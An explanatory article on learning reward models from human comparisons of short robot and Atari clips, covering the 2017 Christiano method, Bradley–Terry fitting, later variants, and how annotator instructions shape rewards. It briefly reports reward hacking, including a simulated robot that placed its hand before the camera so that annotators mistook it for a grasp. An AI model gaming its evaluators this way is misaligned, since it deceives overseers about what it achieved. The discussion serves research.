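# Learning rewards from human comparisons of short clips, and how annotation instructions shape them

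## Why comparisons can replace a written reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, without a written formula for what the agent should achieve. People watch pairs of short recordings of the agent and choose the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the agent learns to behave in ways the reward model scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that this works for simulated robots and Atari games. Developers later applied the same method to text, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it became a standard step in training chatbots.

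The annotators who compare the recordings usually work from written instructions. These instructions define what counts as better, so they partly replace the reward formula used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Reward, return and the Hopper

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. A run of observations and actions is a trajectory, and the total reward along it is the return. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return that the agent can expect. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones, so the quantity to maximise is

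$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

where π is the policy, r with a subscript is the reward at that step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. Christiano and colleagues used 0.995 for their robots, which means that a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61% of an immediate one.

The Hopper, a standard one-legged test robot, illustrates these terms. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the reference documentation for the simulation, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, connected by three hinges. An action is three numbers, the torques at the hinges. An observation is eleven numbers: the torso's height and tilt, the three joint angles, and six velocities. The agent acts every 0.008 seconds, and an episode (one attempt from a fresh start) lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time.

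The benchmark's own reward is meant to make the robot hop to the right. At each step, the robot receives one point for staying "healthy", plus the forward speed of its torso, minus a small penalty for large torques. Healthy mainly means that the torso is more than 0.7 metres up and tilts less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). By default, the episode ends when the robot is no longer healthy. This short formula is enough because the goal is simple and the simulator measures everything relevant to that goal.

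### A backflip is harder to write down

Suppose that the goal is a backflip instead. The benchmark's reward is no help, since under the default rules the attempt is over once the torso has leaned back by 11 degrees. Somebody has to write a new formula. Researchers at OpenAI, which ran the 2017 project together with DeepMind, did so and printed the code in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work. In mathematical form it is

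$$r = s\,(1+0.3h+0.1p+0.05b)$$

Here s is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, and h is the torso's height. The joints' total power, p, is the sum of each joint's torque times its speed, and b is the robot's backward speed.

The formula rewards spin, and rewards it more when the robot is high off the ground. It has no term for landing, which matters only indirectly, because a robot that ends up on its back will find it hard to jump and spin again. The idea of a backflip also gives no reason to set the weight on height at 0.3 instead of 0.5. The researchers took two hours to write the function. The robot did flip, but they found the result "a lot less elegant" than a flip trained from about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The example illustrates the difference but is weak evidence, because it covers only one behaviour and one hand-written formula,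 and the people who judged elegance had built the comparison-based method.

Time is probably a smaller problem than writing the reward correctly. Christiano and colleagues mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, tasks for which the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. A designer can often write a rough approximation, but the agent will then optimise that approximation and may find behaviour that scores well without being what anyone wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking.

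An older alternative to writing a reward is to show the agent what to do. In imitation learning, the agent copies recorded human actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain a demonstration, then trains the agent on that function. Both methods need someone who can perform the task. To demonstrate a backflip on the Hopper, which has one leg and no arms, a person would have to set three torques 125 times a second.

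Judging a task is a different skill from performing it, so people can train an agent to do a task better than they can themselves. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), a survey, describes an experiment in which trainers gave an agent feedback on its actions and also attempted the task themselves. The agent ended up better at it than its trainers. Their feedback was a running evaluation rather than a comparison, but the same point applies to comparisons.

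### Comparing and scoring

Having people give the reward themselves at every step would be impractical, because they would have to watch all of the agent's experience, and modern reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of it. Even the backflip policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, while the evaluator worked for less than one hour. Researchers therefore have to train a reward model on the human judgements and use it to score everything that nobody watches. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

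People can say which of two clips is better without using a fixed scale. A score out of ten looks more informative, but it needs such a scale, and the clips keep changing as the agent learns. Early on, nearly every Hopper clip shows a robot falling over. Later, many may show half a flip or more, so a six from the last ten minutes will hardly mean the same thing as a six from the first ten.

Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the simulated robots and for new behaviours such as the backflip. They give no figures for this, so the claim rests on one team's experience.

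The researchers also tested the learning side without people. A program that knew the benchmark's true reward supplied either the exact total for each clip or only which of two clips had the larger total. For the robots, comparisons worked much better even though they carry less information, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that exact totals are hard to predict. In the Atari games, the researchers had clipped the rewards, so the model in effect predicted only their sign, and neither kind of data worked consistently better. The case for comparisons therefore rests partly on human consistency and partly on what a network can easily fit, and the second part depends on the task.

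A comparison also omits how much better one clip is than the other. An annotator answers "left" whether the left clip is slightly better or enormously better. The reward model has to estimate the size of the difference from many answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption that links that size to the probability of each choice.

### From whole trajectories to short clips

Learning from comparisons began with complete runs. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small robots. An expert may know what the swarm should achieve but be unable to write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what that robot should do. Instead, the robot performs a full run and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. An algorithm then estimates how good a run is and uses that estimate to choose the next run to show. Because the robot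 produces every demonstration, the expert never asks for a movement it physically cannot make.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a maze in runs of 2,000 steps. It reached the target zone after an average of 39 demonstrations when the search used a fitted estimate along with the expert's rankings, compared with 140 when it used the rankings alone. But the expert was a programmed rule, not a person. The rule ranked a run higher if it came closer to the target or reached it sooner, and counted two runs as tied if they differed by less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps.

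A year later Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the number of questions. They chose each new run by how useful they expected the answer to be, and asked only whether that run was better than the best so far. They tested the method on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. After about 15 answers, the agent had caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with an expert's demonstration. A program again answered in place of the expert. Both papers close with the concern that an expert may like or dislike only part of a run. A ranking of complete runs doesn't show which part.

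Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, moved to comparing short snippets of behaviour. An expert compared two snippets that began in the same state and picked the one closer to the desired behaviour. In a bicycle-balancing task, each snippet had 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding; in the other tasks, snippets were far shorter. The researchers argued that people would find such pairs easy to assess, but they used an automated expert, which knew a good policy in advance and answered with some randomness to imitate human error. The shared starting state meant that neither snippet began with an advantage, but it required a simulator that the researchers could set to any state.

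In 2017, Christiano and colleagues also had people compare fragments, shown as video clips of one to two seconds, but the two clips no longer had to start from the same state. One clip may open with the Hopper in mid-air and the other with the Hopper flat on the ground, so the annotator has to separate good movement from a better starting position. Akrour and colleagues had estimated the value of a run as a weighted sum of features. Christiano and colleagues instead used deep networks, which could handle robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and work directly from a game's screen images.

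The researchers also asked people to compare clips. For most of the robot tasks, these people were contractors who knew neither the simulations nor the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and each task needed between several hundred and several thousand comparisons. The researchers estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work on whole trajectories, using less than ten times the human time.

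Before 2017, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had already trained a physical robot, the small e-puck, on a human expert's preferences between its behaviours, as described in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*. The advance in 2017 was to scale this approach to far more complex behaviour, using annotators with no special expertise, at a cost a research group could easily bear.

### Three processes side by side

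Christiano and colleagues' system has two networks, the policy and the reward model, and three processes that run at the same time.

- **Acting.** The policy controls the Hopper, and a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm improves it. Only the source of the reward is unusual: the reward model supplies the number at each step, and the benchmark's own reward stays hidden.
- **Comparing.** A program cuts clips out of the recorded trajectories and shows them to an annotator in pairs. The annotator chooses left, right or a tie, or declares the pair impossible to judge, in which case the system discards it.
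- **Refitting.** A training routine adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the labels collected so far.

Trajectories pass from acting to comparing, labels pass from comparing to refitting, and the reward model's new parameters pass from refitting back to acting. No process waits for another, so the Hopper keeps practising while the annotator decides. The reward for the same movement can change from one hour to the next. Some learning algorithms handle changing rewards poorly, and the researchers took this into account when choosing theirs.

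Annotators have to keep comparing clips throughout training because labels cover only behaviour that the agent has already shown. Training for a backflip would go roughly like this. At first the policy is random, the Hopper topples, and the annotator can only judge which fall was less bad. Eventually a few clips show the torso rotating backwards in the air. The annotator prefers them, the refitted model rewards rotation, and the policy produces more of it. Clips now differ in ways that no earlier label covered, such as whether the robot lands on its foot. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal.

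For each comparison, the database holds only two clips and a label, not the annotator's reasons. If an annotator chose the left clip because the robot was higher, but the researchers cared only about speed, the reward model can distinguish between these two criteria only through other labels.

### Where the instructions come in

The contractors compared clips by applying a short description of each task, not their personal taste, as the word "preference" might suggest. For the ordinary Hopper task, the description put movement to the right first, so a contractor who enjoyed watching backflips was still supposed to pick the robot that moved right.

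Part of the reward is therefore still written down, in the instructions for human annotators. Unlike a formula, annotators can use common sense to fill gaps in the instructions, but they can also fill them in ways the writer did not intend.

This problem hardly arose in the early experiments. The tie rule in the maze is also an instruction, but a program applies it the same way every time. The researchers who wanted the backflip made the comparisons themselves, so they didn't have to explain the goal to anyone. When other people make the comparisons, the learned reward depends on what the instructions ask for, how the annotators interpret them, and what mistakes they make in applying them. Zhang and colleagues note that the instructions given to trainers can change the kind of feedback they give, and advise researchers to control for this.

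Careful annotators can make mistakes even when their instructions are clear. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the annotators' screens. The annotators knew what a grasp was, but they could not see depth in a flat picture. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the display, which made distances easier to judge.

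## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model learns from annotators' answers much as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. The difficulty is that the reward model must score every step, while each answer is about two whole clips.

### From an answer to a stored label

A clip is a run of k consecutive observations (o) and actions (a):

$$\sigma=\big((o_0,a_0),(o_1,a_1),\dots,(o_{k-1},a_{k-1})\big)$$

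In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. Atari clips had 25 steps. The annotator watched a video, but in the robot tasks the reward model received numbers from the simulator, such as joint angles and torques. In the Atari games it received the last four screen images.

The database stores each comparison as a triple (σ¹, σ², μ), where σ¹ and σ² are the two clips and μ is the label. The label is a pair of numbers, one for each clip, that add up to 1.

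| Annotator's answer | μ(1) | μ(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Left is better | 1 | 0 |
| Right is better | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Can't tell | not stored | not stored |

Training treats a "tie" as evidence that the two clips are about equally good and pulls their scores together, whereas "can't tell" has no effect on the model. The two options may feel similar to an annotator, but clicking "tie" because a clip was confusing adds false information.

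Christiano and colleagues report that ties give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. In their Atari games where points are rare, both clips often had a true reward of zero, and the program that produced synthetic labels recorded a tie, but such ties never made up a large majority of the data.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To predict an answer, the system adds up the reward model's numbers over each clip. If S₁ and S₂ are the two totals, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 is

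$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.731, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings similarly gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

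The formula gives every step in a clip the same weight, as if the annotator did not care whether something good happened early or late. Christiano and colleagues note that discounting later steps would also have been reasonable.

The training routine chooses the reward model's parameters to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which measures how surprising the actual labels are under the predicted probabilities:

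$$\text{loss}=-\sum\Big(\mu(1)\log p+\mu(2)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

Here p is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers clip 1, and the sum runs over all stored comparisons.

Suppose the left clip has a total predicted reward of 1.2 and the right clip a total of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts "left" with probability 0.731. If the annotator answers "left", the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. If the annotator answers "right", the loss is 1.313. A tie gives a loss of 0.813, which training can reduce to 0.693 at best, by making the two totals equal.

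The routine then calculates how a slight change in each number would change the loss. After the answer "left", the derivative of the loss with respect to the left total is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269, so raising that total lowers the loss. Because the total is a sum, the same derivative applies to every step in the clip. Training pushes the numbers for all steps of the preferred clip up equally and those for the other clip down by the same amount, regardless of what happened at each step. In practice the numbers won't move by exactly the same amount, because the steps share one network, but nothing in the label favours one step over another.

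### How credit reaches single moments

A reward model can learn which moments matter because the same kinds of moments appear in many comparisons. Suppose a Hopper clip shows a strong push-off followed by a stumble, and an annotator prefers it to a clip of the robot standing still. Training on this pair raises the predicted reward for both the push-off and the stumble. In another pair, the annotator prefers a push-off with a clean landing to a push-off with a stumble. The push-off is in both clips and cancels out, so training raises the reward for the landing and lowers it for the stumble. In a third pair, the annotator prefers standing still to standing followed by a stumble, which lowers the reward for the stumble again.

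No single answer shows it, but the three together imply that a stumble has a lower reward than standing, and that a push-off has a high enough reward to make up for a stumble. The network also gives similar rewards to similar observations, so what it learns about one push-off carries over to others.

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, as expected when a single answer is spread over more steps. With single-step clips, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. No number of labels can show whether annotators reward the Hopper's height or its speed unless some clips show one without the other.

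### What the 2017 system added

With only 700 labels for a typical robot task, a network with several thousand parameters can easily memorise the answers instead of learning a rule that works on new clips. People also make mistakes when they compare clips. Christiano and colleagues modified the basic method in several ways based on early experiments.

The system trains an ensemble of three reward models and averages their outputs. Each model learns from its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so some labels appear more than once and others not at all. Averaging reduces the effect of any one model's errors. The system also uses the disagreement between the models to help choose which clips to show next.

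**Held-out data.** For each predictor, the researchers set aside 1/e of the labels, about 37%, probably because sampling with replacement leaves out that share on average. The system adjusts a penalty on large network weights (ℓ2 regularisation) to keep the loss on these held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. It strengthens the penalty when the ratio is higher, which suggests memorisation, and weakens it when the ratio is lower, which suggests that the penalty is too strict for the network to fit the data well.

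**Random answers.** The researchers assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which changes the prediction to

$$\hat P'=0.9\,\hat P+0.05$$

In the example above, the correction changes 0.731 to 0.708. It matters more for obvious pairs. Under the plain formula, if the totals differ by 10, the chance of an annotator choosing the worse clip is about 0.00005, so a single slip produces a loss of 10. Training would then shrink a correct difference to reduce that loss. With the correction, the prediction stays between 0.05 and 0.95, and no label can produce a loss above about 3.

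Half of the random answers will be right by luck, so the assumption amounts to a minimum error rate of 5%. This rate is the same for all tasks and annotators and was not based on measurements. The assumption covers only random errors. If annotators consistently misjudge a certain kind of clip, the reward model will learn their misjudgement.

**Normalised outputs.** The system shifts and rescales each predictor's output before averaging, so that a predictor with large outputs does not dominate the average. It also normalises the final reward to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. The researchers could do this because comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point or scale.

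In the Atari games, the reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels would not outweigh new ones.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose that somebody adds a constant c to the reward at every step. In a clip with k steps, the total rises by kc. If both clips have the same length, both totals rise by kc and the difference stays the same:

$$(S_1+kc)-(S_2+kc)=S_1-S_2$$

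Every prediction and every loss is unchanged. No number of labels can show which constant is correct.

The scale has a different problem. A more general version of the Bradley–Terry model includes a number β for how consistently the annotator picks the better clip:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(S_1-S_2)}}$$

Doubling all rewards and halving β gives the same predictions, so the labels determine only the product of β and the rewards. The usual method sets β to 1, so the size of the learned rewards depends on how noisy the annotators are. If they choose the better of two clips 73% of the time, the clips' total learned rewards will differ by about 1. If more careful annotators with the same goal choose it 88% of the time, the totals will differ by about 2.

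An annotator who never makes a mistake gives too little information about the size of the differences in reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a choice between a safe action, worth 0, and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is the better choice on average if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. In both cases, a perfectly consistent annotator who compares the outcomes will rank winning first, the safe action second and losing last. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can learn how far apart the outcomes are only from how often annotators give the "wrong" answer.

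If all episodes have the same length, neither the constant nor the scale affects which policy is best, because the constant adds the same amount to every return and a positive scale factor multiplies every return alike. But when the agent's behaviour can end an episode early, the constant can reverse the goal. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a target. An agent that gets there in 5 steps has a return of −5, while one that wanders for 100 steps has −100. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes these returns to +5 and +100, so the best policy is now to avoid the target. The labels for clips of equal length would be identical in both versions.

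Setting the average reward to zero does not solve this. It only picks a constant based on how the agent happens to behave. An agent that expects below-average rewards would then do better to end the episode.

The scale of the learned reward matters when a designer adds a reward or penalty by hand to control when episodes end, though a different scale alone does not reverse the goal. If the learned reward is about 1 per step, a penalty of 5 for falling over cancels the reward from five good steps. If noisier annotators had produced rewards half as large, the same penalty would cancel the reward from ten.

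Christiano and colleagues avoided episodes of varying length. They let the robots carry on after a fall, adding a penalty to the true reward instead of ending the episode, and they hid the ends of Atari games from the agent. They said that ending an episode when the robot falls gives away information about the task, and they wanted the agent to learn from human feedback alone. Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant is partly why fixed lengths are so common in this research. In their grid worlds, where episodes could end early, the standard model performed "catastrophically poorly" with both synthetic and human labels unless they corrected for the constant.

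The same group examined a correction in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023). They let clips continue past the end of an episode and fixed the reward for the extra steps at zero. Adding a constant c to the reward for each real step then raises the total by 3c for a clip with three real steps, but only by c for a clip with one real step and two extra steps. The constant no longer cancels when the clips are compared, so the labels carry information about it.

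In 30 random grid worlds with synthetic labels, this moved the learned rewards closer to the correct zero point, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that the learned reward often still has an arbitrary bias towards ending episodes or prolonging them. For example, an agent that can collect a positive total reward each time it walks in a circle has no incentive to finish the episode.

### Preference Transformer

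The basic method also assumes that a step's reward depends only on what happens at that step, and that annotators weigh all steps equally. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) questioned both assumptions in *Preference Transformer*. An early event in a clip can change how people see a later one, and people tend to judge by striking moments, such as a fall.

Their reward model is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It replaces the plain sum of rewards with a weighted one:

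$$S=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward r̂ at step t can depend on everything in the clip up to that step, while the weight w can depend on the whole clip, including later steps. The rest of the Bradley–Terry formula stays the same. The method reduces to the standard one if the rewards don't depend on earlier steps and the weights are all equal. Because the weights add up to 1, a constant added to every reward still cancels out.

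Kim and colleagues tested the model in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of by trial and error. They labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs per task themselves. The table shows average scores. In the first two rows, a score of 100 is expert performance, and the last row gives success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Standard reward model | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer | True reward |
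|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a four-legged robot through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and Walker | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gains were large in the maze and small for the robot arm. The standard model did about as well on the Walker, a two-legged robot. The model in the second column used history without weights and barely helped in the maze, so the large gain there probably came from the weights or from the transformer design. In the two maze clips plotted in the paper, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

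The double backflip is the clearest example of a task that needs a reward model with access to history. To reward exactly two rotations, the model must take into account how many the robot has already made. With 300 comparisons, the Hopper robot learned the double backflip when trained with a Preference Transformer, but not with a reward model that scored each step alone.

The weights help predict the annotator's answer, but the agent trains on the rewards alone. This fits awkwardly with the method's motivation, because if annotators judge a clip by a few decisive moments, that emphasis affects the policy only indirectly. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in policy training to future work.

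### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed the separate reward model because they doubted that annotators compare summed rewards and because they wanted to avoid reinforcement learning, which can be unstable and require a lot of compute. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on their method and cites both reasons.

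The method assumes that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions fall less far short of the best available ones. It also uses a version of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. In this version, there is an exact link between regret and the best policy: the less likely that policy is to choose an action, the more regret the action carries. A policy's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula:

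$$S=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how much randomness the policy should keep. Training adjusts the policy until these scores predict the labels.

For example, suppose two clips have two steps each, and α and γ are both 1. If the policy gives each action in the first clip a probability of 0.5, the product of these probabilities is 0.25. If it gives each action in the second clip a probability of 0.2, the product is 0.04. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first clip is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. If the annotator prefers it, training makes the actions in the first clip more likely and those in the second less likely.

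This also removes the problem of the undetermined constant, because the probabilities of all possible actions in a situation must add up to 1 and so cannot all rise at once. With limited data, however, many policies predict the labels equally well, including some that favour actions that appear in no clip. To counter this, Hejna and colleagues gave the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

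On six simulated robot-arm tasks, with one synthetic label for every two clips, the method beat the usual two-stage approach on five tasks when the network received numerical state from the simulator, and did about equally well on most tasks when it received images. It used 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for the two-stage approach. But a program generated the labels from regret, which is how the method assumes preferences arise.

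The results with human labels were mixed. With the Hopper and Walker comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected, the method scored 109 on one Hopper dataset, where Preference Transformer scored 87, but 48 on one Walker dataset, where Preference Transformer scored 77. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the answers may not have reflected regret, because a single person had labelled the data by following rules planned in advance. If so, the rules that annotators follow can determine which learning method works best.

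When the researchers had only 100 or 500 human labels, they also had to train a separate model to predict people's choices between whole clips, and use it to label more data. The method avoids a reward for each step, but here it still needed a model of the annotator. It also assumes that the designer knows how heavily the annotator discounts later events.

Direct preference optimisation, a widely used way to train language models from comparisons, is a special case of the method. Here each "clip" is a single action (a complete response), and both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

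### Similarity to the preferred clips

In plain Bradley–Terry training, a wrong label pushes the reward model in the wrong direction, and it pushes hardest when the model was confident of the right answer. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, tried to reduce this effect by no longer fitting individual pairs. Their method, SARA, works as follows:

1. It splits up the pairs and puts all the winning clips in one set and all the losing clips in another. Clips from a tie go into both.
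2. A network turns each clip into a list of numbers. It then divides each set at random into two groups and summarises each group in a single list.
3. Training makes the summaries of the two winning groups similar to each other and different from those of the losing groups. The groups change in every round, so the network has to find features that most winning clips share.
4. After training, the network summarises all the winning clips together. The agent's reward at each step is the similarity between its behaviour so far and this summary, on a scale from −1 to 1.

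A few wrongly labelled clips should have little influence on a summary of the whole set. However, SARA ignores which clip beat which, so it counts a clumsy hop as a winner if it beat a fall and a good hop as a loser if it lost to a better one.

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on four Hopper and Walker datasets and two simulated kitchen datasets, each with 100 to 500 labelled pairs. They reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random, leaving ties alone, and trained eight agents for each setting. One of the three alternatives was a version of Preference Transformer that drops the pairs that fit worst during training, on the theory that these are likely to be mistakes. Another, DPPO, learns a policy without a reward model. Averaging the published scores over the six datasets gives:

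| Labels reversed | Preference Transformer | Same, dropping poor fits | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

With correct labels, SARA has almost no advantage over Preference Transformer. Its advantage appears when 20% of the labels are reversed, which hardly changes its own average. Results vary a lot between individual datasets. On one Hopper dataset with correct labels, DPPO scored 108 and SARA scored 80, but with 20% of the labels reversed, DPPO fell to 29 and SARA scored 85. On one of the kitchen datasets with 40% of the labels reversed, SARA came last.

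Across the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate, SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 and each of the other two methods in 18. The researchers report that these differences are statistically significant (p < 0.01). But their test treats the 24 results as independent, although each dataset appears four times, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

To check that SARA's performance came from its use of sets, the SARA paper also tests a version that compares individual clips and then fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward to the result. On one Hopper dataset with 10% of the labels reversed, this version scored 65, compared with 84 for SARA. On other datasets, the two scored nearly the same.

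The experiments do not show how SARA compares with the simpler correction from 2017. Assuming 10% random answers already limits how much a wrong label can affect the fit, but the published loss for Preference Transformer does not include this assumption. Rajaram and colleagues also reversed labels at random, whereas an annotator who misreads an instruction will repeat the same mistake. If most annotators share the mistake, the features common to the winning clips will include it. The researchers recommend SARA for cases where the annotators are not experts, rather than as a general replacement for the Bradley–Terry model, which they say works well when the labels are good.

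## Choosing clips and training the policy on the learned reward

A reward model learns only from the clips that annotators see. Whoever runs the training has to decide how long the clips should be, which pairs to show, and how to spread the comparisons over time. The policy has to learn from a reward that changes as new labels arrive.

### Clip length

Longer clips help more per clip but less per frame, so the best length depends on how quickly people can judge them. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, annotators needed a while to understand the situation, so cutting the clips further saved little time. For longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to pick the shortest length in this proportional range, which gave 1.5 seconds for the robots and about 1.7 seconds (25 steps) for the Atari games.

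Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) also found in *PEBBLE*, a later version of the method, that a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk better from longer clips than from single time steps. They believe longer clips give the reward model more context. Annotators need context too, and in Qbert, a game about hopping between coloured blocks, Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short clips were confusing and hard to evaluate.

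### Choosing pairs by disagreement

To choose which pairs of clips to show annotators, the 2017 system first draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs. Each of the three reward models in the ensemble predicts which clip the annotator would prefer, and the system keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

Suppose the three models give the left clip a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of winning. They have learned different things from the labels so far, and an answer will help to correct at least one of them. If all three models predict 50%, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair, whose clips may be equally good. Entropy sampling, another common rule, would favour such a pair because it selects for predictions close to 50%.

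Christiano and colleagues call their rule for choosing pairs a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random. They do not explain why, but three models trained on only a few hundred labels may disagree most about odd clips that stop mattering once the agent improves. Ideally, the program would choose the pair whose answer would improve the agent most on average, but that would require predicting how the policy would change after each possible answer.

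Selecting pairs by uncertainty did better in later tests. Lee and colleagues found that both disagreement and entropy beat random selection on the four-legged robot, though not on two simpler robots. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, the same two rules outperformed the alternatives, even though they led to more ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible was slower and no better than choosing at random.

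Choosing pairs by entropy can also fail badly. When Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried it in *UBP2* on a simulated robot arm that had to open a door, the average success rate was 0.1%. Their own rule favours pairs with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty, so that annotators spend their time on promising behaviour. Without this rule, their system's average success over ten robot-arm tasks fell from 76% to 69%.

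All of these comparisons between rules used synthetic labels. A program can label any pair instantly, but the pairs on which three reward models disagree may also be hard for people to judge.

A reward model that predicts preferences better does not always produce a better policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared several learning methods, each with random and with actively chosen pairs. The reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but policies trained with them from fixed recordings on 12 tasks all performed about equally well.

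### Asking less often over time

The reward model needs many labels early, because a bad reward can set the policy on the wrong course. It also needs labels later, because the agent keeps reaching new situations. Christiano and colleagues balanced these needs with a falling label rate. For the robots, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy, which is 175 out of 700. After that, the rate fell with the number of training steps T:

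$$\text{rate}\propto\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T+2{,}000{,}000}$$

After two million steps, the system asks half as often as at the start, and after six million a quarter as often.

In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons used clips from an untrained policy. The reward model trained on these comparisons for 200 passes before the policy started learning, to reduce the risk that the policy would irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model. The label rate then fell more slowly, halving after five million frames.

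A program can follow such a schedule exactly, but the contractors worked at uneven rates. The researchers blame the irregular progress of their human-trained Hopper on one contractor who didn't follow the usual schedule. If many labels arrive at once, they cover only what the agent is doing at that time.

### Learning from a reward that changes

The reward model keeps changing, so an algorithm that stores old experience with its old rewards would learn partly from outdated judgements. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which run the current policy, score its actions, make the better-scoring actions more likely, and then collect fresh experience.

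For the robots, the researchers used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update. TRPO relies on that limit to keep the agent exploring, which may not be enough if the reward changes after the policy has settled on a behaviour. They therefore added a small bonus for randomness in the actions and left TRPO's other settings at values that worked for ordinary rewards. For Atari, they used another policy gradient method, advantage actor-critic, with its standard settings.

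### What the 2017 agents learned

The researchers trained agents on human labels, on synthetic labels and on the benchmark's true reward, then evaluated all of them by the true reward. They removed features that would have made the comparison unfair. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, because a reward model could have learned to read it. They dropped the robots' penalty for large torques, because annotators cannot see torque in a video.

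The eight robot tasks were Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant, Reacher, and a single and a double pendulum. Each task had one run with 700 human labels and others with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on every task, although their training was less stable. Human labels were usually slightly less effective than synthetic ones, but they worked better on the Ant task, apparently because annotators were asked to prefer a robot that stood upright.

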